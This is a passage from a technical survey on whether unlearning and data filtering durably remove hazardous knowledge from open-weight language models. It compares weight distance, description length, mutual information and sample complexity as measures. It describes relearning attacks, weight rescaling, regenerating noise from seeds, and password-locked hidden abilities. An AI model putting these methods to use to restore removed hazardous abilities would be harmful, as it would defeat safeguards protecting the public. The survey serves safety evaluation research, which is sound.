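| GradDiff | 0.8 | 0.003% | 0.430 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.001% | 0.300 |
| RMU (Li and colleagues) | 1.3 | 0.002% | 0.644 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.269% | 0.144 |
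| FRP | 111.3 | 2.083% | 0.059 |

GradDiff, NPO and RMU are dense methods, which change most weights a little. Of the three, RMU moved the weights farthest and had the most recovery. Selective pruning moved the weights almost 40 times as far as leaving the facts out of training did, but its recovery was 14 times as great.

The alignment score clearly separates pruning from dense methods but ranks the dense methods poorly. NPO has the lowest score of the three even though it recovered the least. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score does little to distinguish such methods from one another. Its success also depends on how they measure importance. When they replaced their importance measure with a common gradient-based one, the correlation changed sign, to +0.57.

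A high score also does not mean that knowledge is permanently out of reach. When the attack made ten passes over its data instead of one, extraction strength for FRP rose from 0.062 to 0.752. It reached 0.365 even for the model trained without the facts, because the attack data contained them. The reasoning behind the score applies mainly to attacks that train on retained data. Training on the forgotten text makes the relevant inputs active again, and an attacker who edits weights directly does not need a gradient.

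### Why damaged models seem durable

An edit that wrecks a model usually moves its weights a long way, and a short attack may not repair the damage, so the model looks both distant and resistant. In one test, Chen and colleagues deleted the largest 3% of the weights in certain layers. The model ended up at a distance of 236 from the original, about twice as far as FRP, and recovered almost nothing, but its general ability had also fallen to zero. Including such models in a correlation would make distance look like a much better predictor of resistance than it is.

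Random noise can also mislead a developer who looks only at distance and recovery. Chen and colleagues added noise to many of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved them a distance of 404 from the original, compared with 443 for FRP. The noisy model still scored 56.2% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, compared with 58.3% for the original, and an attack with retained data lowered the score slightly. The noise would therefore rate about as highly as FRP on distance and recovery, although it had removed almost no knowledge for an attack to restore.

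Comparing edits of the same size avoids part of this problem. At a distance of about 120, recovery was 0.144 for selective pruning and 0.049 for FRP. But FRP had also reduced general ability more, to 0.366 compared with 0.499 for selective pruning, so its better targeting may not explain the whole difference.

### What lies between the original and the unlearned model

The straight line between two models' weights is more useful for showing how forgetting happens. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, interpolated along this line from original language models to unlearned ones. For much of the way, the interpolated models behaved like the original. Word-for-word recall fell first, and knowledge of the content fell later, often within a small part of the line.

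An attacker may therefore not need to reverse the whole weight change. If strong forgetting appears only in the last fifth of the line, reversing that fifth undoes most of the forgetting. The full distance would then be five times as far as the attacker needs to move the weights.

Models in the same low-loss region can also differ in ways that distance and loss don't show. Cheng and Amiri connected two models unlearned with RMU by a path along which recall and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a measure of whether the model still leaks which texts it trained on swung between −100 and +100.

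In another experiment, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of several unlearned models from such a path. The averaged model resisted relearning better than a model produced by ordinary unlearning. Averaging can't place a model farther from the original than the farthest model in the average, so greater distance probably doesn't explain the improvement. They attribute it to a smoother loss around the averaged weights.

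Barriers did not work as well for language models as for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues measured them for 42 healthy TOFU checkpoints from dense methods and FRP. Every barrier was zero, although recovery varied widely. Only selective pruning produced barriers above zero.

A high barrier on the straight line between two models would not isolate either one, because an attacker could take a curved path. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, trained curved paths between original and unlearned image classifiers by adjusting a third set of weights that bends the line. They wanted to find better unlearned models along the curve, but an attacker could use the same technique to look for a way around a barrier.

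An attacker can also change the weights without following a continuous path. The model $y = abx$ returns its input unchanged when $a = b = 1$ and also when $a = b = -1$. Every continuous path between these two versions passes through a model with $a = 0$, which outputs zero for every input, but an attacker can get directly from one version to the other by flipping the signs of both weights.

### The same model at any distance

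The model $y = abx$ also shows that distance can be large when nothing has changed. Multiply $a$ by $t$ and divide $b$ by $t$, and the output remains $abx$. Starting from $a = b = 1$, the weights have moved

$$\sqrt{(t-1)^2 + (1 - 1/t)^2}$$

which is about 99 when $t = 100$. A developer could create any distance this way without removing any ability. Rescaling can affect how quickly gradient descent works, as it did for the attention layers of the unlearned BERT-Tiny, but the attacker can rescale the weights again before training.

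The problem affects the image classifiers too. ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before it has almost no effect on the network's predictions, so a defense that rewards distance can increase it partly by enlarging the weights. Larger weights also need larger updates to produce the same change in the predictions. Siddiqui and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for relearning, so some of the resistance they attribute to distance might disappear at a higher rate.

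### Other harmful models may be closer

Moving away from the original does not necessarily mean moving away from harmful models, because the original is only one member of the harmful set $H$. The distance that matters is the one to the nearest member:

$$d(\theta, H) = \inf_{M \in H} \lVert\theta - M\rVert \le \lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{orig}}\rVert$$

The distance between the defended weights and the original is therefore only an upper bound on their distance to $H$, but showing that a defense is durable requires a lower bound. Suppose harmful models sit at 0 and 10 on a line, and a defense moves the weights from 0 to 9. The weights are now 9 away from the original but only 1 away from another harmful model.

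The noisy Qwen model is an extreme case. It is 404 from the original in weight space, but if scores of 55% on the cybersecurity test and 70% on general knowledge are enough to count as harmful, it already belongs to $H$, so its distance to the nearest harmful model is zero.

### A known destination costs nothing to reach

If an attacker has a file with the difference $\Delta$ between the defended and original weights, computing $\theta + \Delta$ takes the same amount of computation whether the length of $\Delta$ is 1 or 1,000. The only real obstacle is getting the information, as with copying a harmful model from a list. For some defenses, the attacker needs only a description of $\Delta$ that is much shorter than the whole file.

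Weight Distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. For 11 million weights, that amounts to a distance of about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$$

Software normally generates such noise from a random seed, so anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. An attacker who does not know a 32-bit seed would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. The training that follows the noise would complicate this attack, and noise from a truly random source would prevent it. The distance would be about 66 for both kinds of noise.

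A short distance can also be hard to cover. The TOFU model trained without the forgotten facts is 3.3 from a model that knows all of them, much closer than the pruned models are, but one pass of the attack recovered almost nothing. Knowing that a harmful model is nearby does not help an attacker who doesn't know which of billions of weights to change, or in which direction.

### Can distance be repaired?

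One possible repair is to take the smallest distance from any equivalent version of the release to any harmful model:

$$d^*(\theta) = \inf_g \inf_{M \in H} \lVert g\theta - M\rVert$$

where $g$ covers the function-preserving rescalings. Unfortunately, this can make the distance meaningless. Suppose that a release of $y = abx$ has both weights at 0.5, so that $ab = 0.25$, and that the harmful models are those with $ab = 1$. Rescaling the release to $a = 50$ and $b = 0.005$ leaves its outputs alone. Raising $b$ to 0.02 now makes it harmful, a move of only 0.015. A larger rescaling makes the move smaller still, so $d^*$ is zero. The same happens for every release of this model unless both weights are zero.

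A developer can avoid this by choosing one standard version of each model, much as Opazo did for flatness by centering the weights. For example, if the two weights must be equal, the release is about 0.71 from the nearest harmful model. This removes the arbitrary part of the distance, but an attacker can start from a different version.

The repaired distance would still be very hard to compute, because the developer would have to find the nearest harmful model, which means solving the attacker's search problem. Any harmful model the developer does find gives only an upper bound on the distance. For harmful models with other architectures, the distance from the released model is undefined until someone decides how to match up their weights.

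A lower limit requires a bound on how quickly the harmful loss can fall. If the loss at release is $\ell_0$, a harmful model needs a loss of $\epsilon$ or less, and the gradient is never longer than $G$ anywhere within distance $r$ of the release, then

$$d(\theta, H) \ge \min\left(r,\; \frac{\ell_0 - \epsilon}{G}\right)$$

For a required drop of 2 and a $G$ of 10, no harmful model can be closer than 0.2, provided $r$ is at least 0.2. Like a certificate on attack steps, this result needs a bound that holds throughout the region, not just at the released weights.

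Even an exact distance would prove only that an attack needs at least a few training steps. With Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, a typical step moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, one step can move a model with 8 billion weights by up to about 0.9. If every harmful model were proven to be at least 10 away, an attacker would need at least about 11 such steps, or at least two at ten times the rate. The proof would not limit an attacker who edits the weights directly, and it would not show that an attack needs any minimum number of examples or amount of outside information.

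## Description length as a measure of reach

Unlike weight-space distance, description length measures how much an attacker has to know. It is the number of bits in the shortest set of instructions that gets the defended model to do the harmful task.

### The shortest program

The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, where the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) also describes a conditional version, the length of the shortest program that outputs one object given another as input. The conditional complexity is tiny if the input is a long document and the output is the same document with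 one word changed.

An attacker wants a program that performs well on a task, which is a looser requirement than producing one exact string. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapt the definition accordingly. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at score $d$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $d$:

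$$C(T_d) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge d\}$$

Conditional task complexity lets the program read a model's weights $\theta$ as well:

$$C(T_d \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge d\}$$

The information a model holds about the task is the difference between the two:

$$I(T_d; \theta) = C(T_d) - C(T_d \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the shortest standalone program for a task is 10 billion bits long, but a program that can use the model's weights needs only 5,000 bits. The model would then hold almost 10 billion bits of information about the task.

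Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed these definitions to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that language models learn nearly everything in their initial training and that later training only draws out what they already learned. In their terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks with a high $C(T_d)$ have a low $C(T_d \mid \theta)$. An attacker who wants to remove a safeguard hopes this is true of harmful tasks.

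The measure avoids several of the problems with distance. Rescaling the weights without changing the model's outputs changes the complexity by at most the few bits needed to describe the rescaling. SpecDef likewise adds only the length of the short instructions that undo it.

### Three ways to build a short program

No algorithm can calculate $C(T_d \mid \theta)$ in general, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs from compressed data, adapters and prompts.

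A data program contains a few training examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model. The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so text that the model already predicts well takes little space. An adapter program contains the trained weights of a small add-on, such as a LoRA. A prompt program does not change the weights. It contains a compressed prompt with some solved examples, sometimes preceded by an explanation of the task.

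The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following simple formatting rules. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, the size of a photograph, raised it only to 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

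Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed data among those of medium length, and adapters only among the longest. The size of a weight change can greatly overstate its information content. Storing one bit for each weight of SmolLM3 takes about 3 billion bits, but a program can recreate the weight change by training on the mathematics training set, which takes only about 30 million bits to store.

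Pretraining makes these short programs possible. With random weights, the best program of any length got the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.1% in mathematics, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, extending programs beyond about 10,000 bits added little. Post-training had included material on both mathematics and formatting rules, which may explain part of the drop in program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested translation and a reasoning task.

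A safeguard has to make the necessary program longer, whereas post-training makes it shorter. All the tasks in these experiments are harmless. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using the measure for unsafe tasks but do not test it on them. They suggest that if $I(T_d; \theta)$ is low for an unsafe task, releasing the weights does not make the task easier. But they have no way of estimating $C(T_d)$, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. The comparison also assumes that the attacker would otherwise start with no model, but most attackers can download one.

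The lengths depend on what counts as part of the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python and all its libraries as free. The scripts they list take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so ordinary code makes up at least 48% of the 4,358-bit program. A different programming language would change every complexity by at most a constant, but a constant of a few thousand bits matters when the whole program is this short. They acknowledge that someone could abuse the rule by putting an entire program into a library and loading it in one line. For a security estimate, treating that library as free might even be right, because an attack that anyone can install takes the next attacker almost no effort.

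The lengths also exclude the work of finding the program, which for Vergara-Browne and colleagues included training the adapters on as many as 395,000 mathematics examples.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Other researchers have estimated how little information a model needs by limiting how many parameters fine-tuning can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits, and a short random seed can specify which ones to change. These figures are also upper bounds, since another choice of parameters might work better.

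Such small changes probably bring out an ability that the model already has. A model that lacks the knowledge needs more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that is meant to separate the two cases. Imagine that a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on it, and they continue in the same way with the next answer. The more the model learns, the fewer bits each new answer takes. If $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before the $i$th of $n$ answers, the excess description length is

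$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits that the final model needs for a new answer. The sum is what the sender transmits, and the subtracted term is what training could not remove.

Suppose a model starts at 2 bits per answer, and training on 100 examples brings it down to 0.1. If it drops to 0.1 after five examples, the sender transmits 19.5 bits, and the excess is 9.5. If it falls steadily across all 100 examples, the sender transmits about 105 bits, and the excess is about 95. The final score is the same in both cases, but the model absorbs about ten times as much information in the second. If the answers are random, the number of bits per answer never falls for new questions, and the expected excess is zero however long the training lasts.

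*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a comparable ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more bits.

A single example can be enough because it may show which of several known behaviors the user wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and that one example shows which kind to give. They also argue that a yes-or-no label can remove more than one bit of uncertainty. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one gives "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner has identified the rule and gained 10 bits. But encoding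 that answer also takes 10 bits, because the learner had given "yes" a probability of one in 1,024. A yes-or-no answer to a randomly chosen question carries at most one bit on average.

In these terms, removing a refusal looks like elicitation, and restoring filtered knowledge looks like teaching. Reversing unlearning could be either, depending on how much knowledge is left in the weights. Excess description length might help to tell which, but it does not measure the minimum information an attacker needs. It does not count the information in the questions or the training algorithm, although Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description under this kind of coding has to include the learning algorithm. The result also changes with the learning rate and other settings, so each measurement applies to only one attack procedure.

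### A limit that more compute cannot lift

For knowledge that is really missing from the weights, a simple count gives a lower bound. Take any fixed, deterministic attack procedure $F$ that receives the defended weights and an input $u$ of $b$ bits. The same input always produces the same model, and there are only $2^b$ possible inputs, so

$$|\{F(\theta, u) : u \in \{0,1\}^b\}| \le 2^b$$

The $b$ bits must cover everything that varies between attacks, including the settings, the random seed and the contents of the training examples. Running time does not appear in the bound. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives the equivalent rule for single objects: the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of its input plus that of the program, apart from a constant.

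Suppose that a harmful task depends on 1,000 independent facts, each the answer to a four-choice question, and that the weights contain no information about any of them. Every possible answer key is then equally likely. A single model has at most a $2^{-1372.5}$ chance of scoring 90% or more. An attack with $b$ bits of input can produce at most $2^b$ models, so the chance that even one of them succeeds is at most $2^{b-1372.5}$. With 1,300 bits, this chance is less than one in $10^{21}$.

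The attacker therefore needs about 1,373 bits. The number comes from the cost per fact,

$$2 - h(0.1) - 0.1\log_2 3 \approx 1.3725$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits. The attacker can save about 0.47 bits per fact by not specifying which tenth of the answers will be wrong, and about 0.16 by not specifying which wrong answer the model gives. The same formula works for other scores:

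| Score on the 1,000 questions | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0 bits |
| 50% | 208 bits |
| 60% | 395 bits |
| 75% | 792 bits |
| 90% | 1,373 bits |
| 100% | 2,000 bits |

Extra computation cannot replace these bits, because the attacker has nothing that distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones. Levin proves more generally that processing one object, with or without randomness, cannot be expected to increase the information it contains about another by more than a constant.

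Outside feedback can help the attacker. If the attacker can submit models to a test that returns only the number of correct answers, with 1,001 possible results, each submission supplies at most about 10 bits, so the attacker would need at least 138 submissions. Laboratory experiments can also supply missing facts, but they are much more expensive.

For public facts, the bound hardly matters. The 1,373 bits fit into 172 bytes, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 305 million tokens of biology papers. Whether the bound restricts an attacker depends on how hard the facts are to obtain. One can account for this by treating public text as another free input and measuring $C(T_d \mid \theta, L)$, where $L$ is everything the attacker can download. If $L$ contains 10 billion documents and one of them states all the missing facts, about 33 bits are enough to identify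 it. If no public document contains the facts, the attacker must get all 1,373 bits elsewhere.

The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy. After unlearning, the weights may still contain the answers in some form. A model that never saw a fact can sometimes infer it from general biology, in which case the attacker doesn't have to supply it. To rely on the bound, a developer has to show that the weights contain no information about the facts, and low test scores don't establish that.

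A public benchmark is a very short task. O'Brien and colleagues kept 868 WMDP-bio questions after removing the easily guessed ones, and the answer key for those questions is 1,736 bits, or 217 bytes. A program that looks up answers in this key would get a perfect score without any ability in biology, so measuring recovered knowledge usefully requires questions on facts that the attack data left out.

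### Estimates that err on the wrong side

Apart from the counting bound, all the results so far are upper bounds, but a claim of durability needs a lower bound. If a developer applies unlearning and the shortest known program for restoring the harmful ability is 10 million bits long, a 5,000-bit program could still exist.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for shorter programs by combining compressed data with a small number of trained parameters that set how much each batch of examples changes each layer. Despite extensive experiments, they found it hard to improve on their existing results. They say it is unclear whether the original programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor at finding shorter ones.

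Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general by checking all the short candidate programs, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that considers only programs that finish within set limits on time and memory. This version is computable, and its value falls toward the unrestricted complexity as the limits rise. But checking every program of up to 1,000 bits would still mean running about $2^{1001}$ programs.

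### Short programs that are hard to find

A short program may be useless to an attacker who cannot find it. Suppose a developer uses a 128-bit key to encrypt the part of a model that gives it a harmful ability, then publishes the encrypted weights and the decryption code. Anyone who has the key can restore the ability with a program only slightly longer than 128 bits. By description length, this ability is much easier to reach than the 1,000 missing facts.

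If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker without the key has to guess it, which takes about $2^{127}$ guesses on average. At a trillion guesses per second, that would take about $5 \times 10^{18}$ years, while collecting 1,000 facts from public papers might take an afternoon. Description length therefore ranks the two obstacles in the wrong order, because the key has the shorter description.

The unrestricted complexity $C(T_d \mid \theta)$ need not include the key's length, because a program can try each key in turn and stop when the decrypted model passes a test of the harmful ability. This program contains only the search loop and the test. It would run for longer than the age of the universe, but the unrestricted complexity sets no limit on running time.

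Levin's measure $Kt$ corrects this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A program that contains the key runs quickly but needs 128 bits to store it. A program that searches for the key doesn't need those bits, but its running time adds about 127 to the measure. Apart from the ordinary code, the two totals are about the same, so leaving out the key doesn't help the attacker. The six-bit example has the same tradeoff between bits and trials, but here the search is too long for anyone to carry out.

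The exchange rate suits blind guessing but is a poor guide to fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations for O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 63, so the compute counts as 63 bits, the space taken by eight characters of text. A million times as much compute would add only 20 bits. An attacker can download another 20 bits of text for free, but guessing another 20 bits of a key takes a million times as much work, so a single total can't reflect both situations.

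*Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* raises another difficulty, which is that the machine-dependent constant is large enough to hide the difference between length and length plus log time, even for a computation that ran for the age of the universe. At a billion steps per second, the log time term for such a computation would be only about 88 bits, far less than the differences between the scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used.

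It therefore seems better to keep length and compute separate. Let $C_c$ be the length of the shortest program that succeeds within compute $c$, given the weights and the attacker's examples $D$. If the score includes a test of general ability, a safeguard is durable at the budget $(c, n, b)$ when

$$C_c(T_d \mid \theta, D) > b$$

for the sets of $n$ examples that the attacker could plausibly collect. This is essentially the condition that no procedure in the reachable set produces a harmful model, written as a length. With the encrypted model, an attacker who knows 100 bits of the key can search the other 28, while one who knows nothing cannot finish. The limit on $b$ distinguishes between them.

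Ordinary training can fail to find a program that is short and quick to run, even when nothing is encrypted. Shaw and colleagues built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by setting a network's weights by hand, and it worked well on new cases. It scored better than the alternatives on their training objective, but standard optimizers starting from random weights never found it.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide certain abilities until the prompt contains a password. The weights behind a hidden ability are not encrypted, so an attacker may be able to restore it by fine-tuning, without ever learning the password. The password's length doesn't measure how hard that attack is. $Kt$ takes the minimum over all programs, including the fine-tuning attack, so a developer who estimated it from the password alone would get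 a number that is far too high.

### What mutual information measures instead

Some work on unlearning and filtering measures information in a different way, and a developer could easily confuse the two. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. If a model's outputs have zero mutual information with the right answers, those outputs don't help anyone predict the answers. Mutual information measures what the released model reveals, but not how many bits an attacker would have to add.

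Rosati and colleagues show in *Removing Information Content* how far apart these can be. In one of their examples, the input $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is always zero, so it has no mutual information with the answer. The loss on any set of examples is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

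which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 therefore sets $a$ to 1 and solves the task. The developer can obtain the same release by filtering, by never training $a$ on the harmful data. No formula that uses only mutual information can guarantee more than one step of resistance when the information is zero, because it would be wrong for this model.

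Description length correctly rates this task as easy. With this model, the remaining choice is essentially whether to return the input or its opposite, which takes about one bit, and a single example supplies that bit. The instruction "set $a$ to 1" is also very short. Description length also correctly rates the task as easy for the two-weight model with both weights at zero, although gradient descent never solves that one.

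The unlearned BERT-Tiny shows a similar mismatch in a trained language model. Rosati and colleagues estimated how much information about the target labels a simple classifier could read from the model's last layer. They got about 0.66 bits before unlearning, 0.17 afterwards, and 0.20 for a model with random weights. By this estimate, the unlearned model held slightly less usable information than the random one, but it regained the ability in far fewer steps.

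High mutual information doesn't guarantee a quick attack either. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, the model is a single number $\theta$ that starts at zero. The only harmful example has a label $Y$ of either 1 or −1, and every safe example has the label zero. The harmful example moves $\theta$ to $\eta Y$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each later safe example multiplies it by $1 - \eta$. The sign of $\theta$ still reveals $Y$ however small $\theta$ becomes, so the mutual information stays at one bit wherever the harmful example comes in the sequence.

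With a learning rate of 0.5, $\theta$ ends with a magnitude of 0.5 if the harmful example comes last, and about 0.0005 if ten safe examples follow it. If the attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example at a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 12 steps for the first model and 19 for the second. A filtered model that never saw the example also takes 19 steps, so the bit buried in the second model does not speed up fine-tuning.

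An attacker who reads the weights directly can do better. The rule "replace $\theta$ by its sign" recovers $Y$ from the buried model in one operation and without data, but it doesn't recover $Y$ from the filtered model. Counting training steps gives the two releases the same tamper resistance, but description length distinguishes them because the filtered release requires one more bit of outside information. This distinction holds only if the weights are precise enough, since rounding $\theta$ to the nearest hundredth would erase its sign.

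Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect of training order in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model. They placed the same amount of target training at different points in a longer run on other data. Recovery tended to be faster when the target data came later, both for sorting news articles by topic and for generating text. They did not measure the mutual information in these models, so the experiments show only that order affects recovery.

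Rosati and colleagues also use rescaling to question the evidence for data filtering. With the weights as published, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attack's training questions after 293 updates, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Multiplying the filtered model's query weights by 8 and dividing its key weights by 8 raised its accuracy to 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account.

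The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The rescaling takes only a few bits to describe, so a speed gap that it removes was never good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge. But accuracy on the training questions can rise because the model memorizes their answers. On questions outside the attack data, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model, which had not been rescaled to speed it up, scored 60.0%. Each model had three runs, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points respectively, so the gap could be due to chance or to knowledge that the filtered model still lacks.

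## How much data recovery takes

A few thousand extra steps of fine-tuning take very little compute, so O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text on a hazardous subject to be scarcer than computing power. If they are right, the number of examples an attack needs matters more than the number of steps.

### The best learner and one recipe

In terms of the attacker's budget, sample complexity (the smallest number of task examples from which some learner reaches the target score) is

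$$n^*(\theta; c, b) = \min\left\{n : \max_{A}\,\Pr\left[A(\theta, D_n) \in H\right] \ge p\right\}$$

$D_n$ is a random draw of $n$ examples from the material an attacker could collect, and $A$ covers every procedure within the limits on compute and information. The developer chooses $p$, the lowest chance of a successful attack at which the safeguard counts as having failed. The safeguard is durable at the budget $(c, n, b)$ whenever $n$ is below $n^*$.

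Without the limit on information, $n^*$ would always be zero, because a procedure could contain the answers. Learning theory usually avoids this problem by requiring a single learner that works whatever the right answers are.

An experiment with one recipe gives only an upper limit on $n^*$. Suppose a safeguard makes a model choose the letter after the right one in every multiple-choice question, so it answers C when the answer is B. An attacker who suspects this needs one example to confirm it, while ordinary fine-tuning might need hundreds to undo the safeguard.

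### Testing on facts the attacker never supplied

Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret. Take again the task made up of 1,000 independent four-choice facts, and two models that both score 25% on it. One has never learned any of the facts, while the other knows them all but has learned to hide them. If an attacker trains the ignorant model on $n$ of the facts, and it memorizes those and guesses the rest, its expected score is

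$$\frac{n + (1000 - n)/4}{1000}$$

One model needs 867 examples to reach 90%, while the other might need only a handful. After training on 867 examples, both would pass 90%, so the score would not show which model had needed that many.

The ignorant model still scores about 25% on the 133 remaining facts, because learning some independent facts does not help it guess the others. If the other model scores far above 25% on them, those facts must already have been in its weights.

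In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this idea into a test of unlearning. They split a set of facts into $T$, which the attacker gets, and $V$, which the attacker never sees. After the developer unlearns both, the attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$, and the researchers measure its accuracy on $V$. Training on $T$ might undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it cannot teach the model the answers in $V$.

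They built four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- The years of major events in the 20th century.
- Questions from MMLU, grouped into subjects that have little to do with one another.
- Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. To keep $T$ from giving away answers in $V$, they removed questions that looked alike, which left 785 of 3,260.
- The birth years of people with randomly generated names. No model could know these, so they first had to teach them by fine-tuning.

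Each attack used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP; GradDiff, which raises the loss on text to forget while lowering it on text to retain; and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger kept only unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn each fact and multiple-choice questions to attack, so the attack also had to work across formats.

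They report a recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ after attacking the unlearned model}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ after attacking the original model}}$$

For the three sets of facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on $V$ after the attack stayed high even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

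The recovery rate is slightly inflated because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, but a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a rate of 36% from guessing. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered about 81%, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

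Deeb and Roger chose the best of six learning rates and six stopping points by accuracy on $V$, which could also have raised the results. Their control suggests that this made little difference. When they ran the attack on a model that had never learned the random birth years, the best score was 31.2%, roughly what picking the best of many settings would produce by chance.

They also tested a case in which they knew which layers held the facts. They taught a model the random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. The unlearning lowered accuracy on the facts to forget from 98% to 35%, even though the layers that had learned them were unchanged. The attack raised it to 83%.

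A failed attack is harder to interpret. After ordinary unlearning of the random birth years, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, and guessing alone gives at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easy to reverse. The attack succeeded in an earlier version of the experiment, in which a few names appeared twice with different birth years. A reviewer asked about the duplicates, and the result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced them.

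A failed attack also does not prove that the facts are gone. If a safeguard hid each fact in a different part of the model, training the model to reveal one would not reveal the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. It would not work for the ability to write code, because practice on one half of that skill improves the other half, however the skill is divided.

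In this experiment, 628 examples were enough to recover the other facts. Deeb and Roger did not look for the smallest number that would work, so the minimum could be much lower.

### The same attack on a model that never learned the facts

If the attack data contain the forgotten facts, an unlearned model may recover them from its own weights or learn them again from the data. An auditor can also run the same attack on a model that never knew the facts, which shows how much a model can learn from the data alone.

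Chen and colleagues include this comparison in their experiments on TOFU. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes the benchmark as 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in total. The three forget sets contain 1%, 5% and 10% of the pairs. Because the authors are fictional, no language model has learned the answers before it is fine-tuned on them, as *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Each forget set has its own reference model, fine-tuned only on the pairs about the remaining authors.

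The attack was a single pass over the forgotten pairs, the retained pairs or both. The scores below are for extraction strength, the measure of word-for-word recall. The reference does not score exactly zero, probably because the last words of some answers are easy to guess. These are the averages over the three forget sets for the model with 1 billion parameters:

| Model | Before the attack | Change: retained pairs | Change: forgotten pairs | Change: both |
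|---|---|---|---|---|
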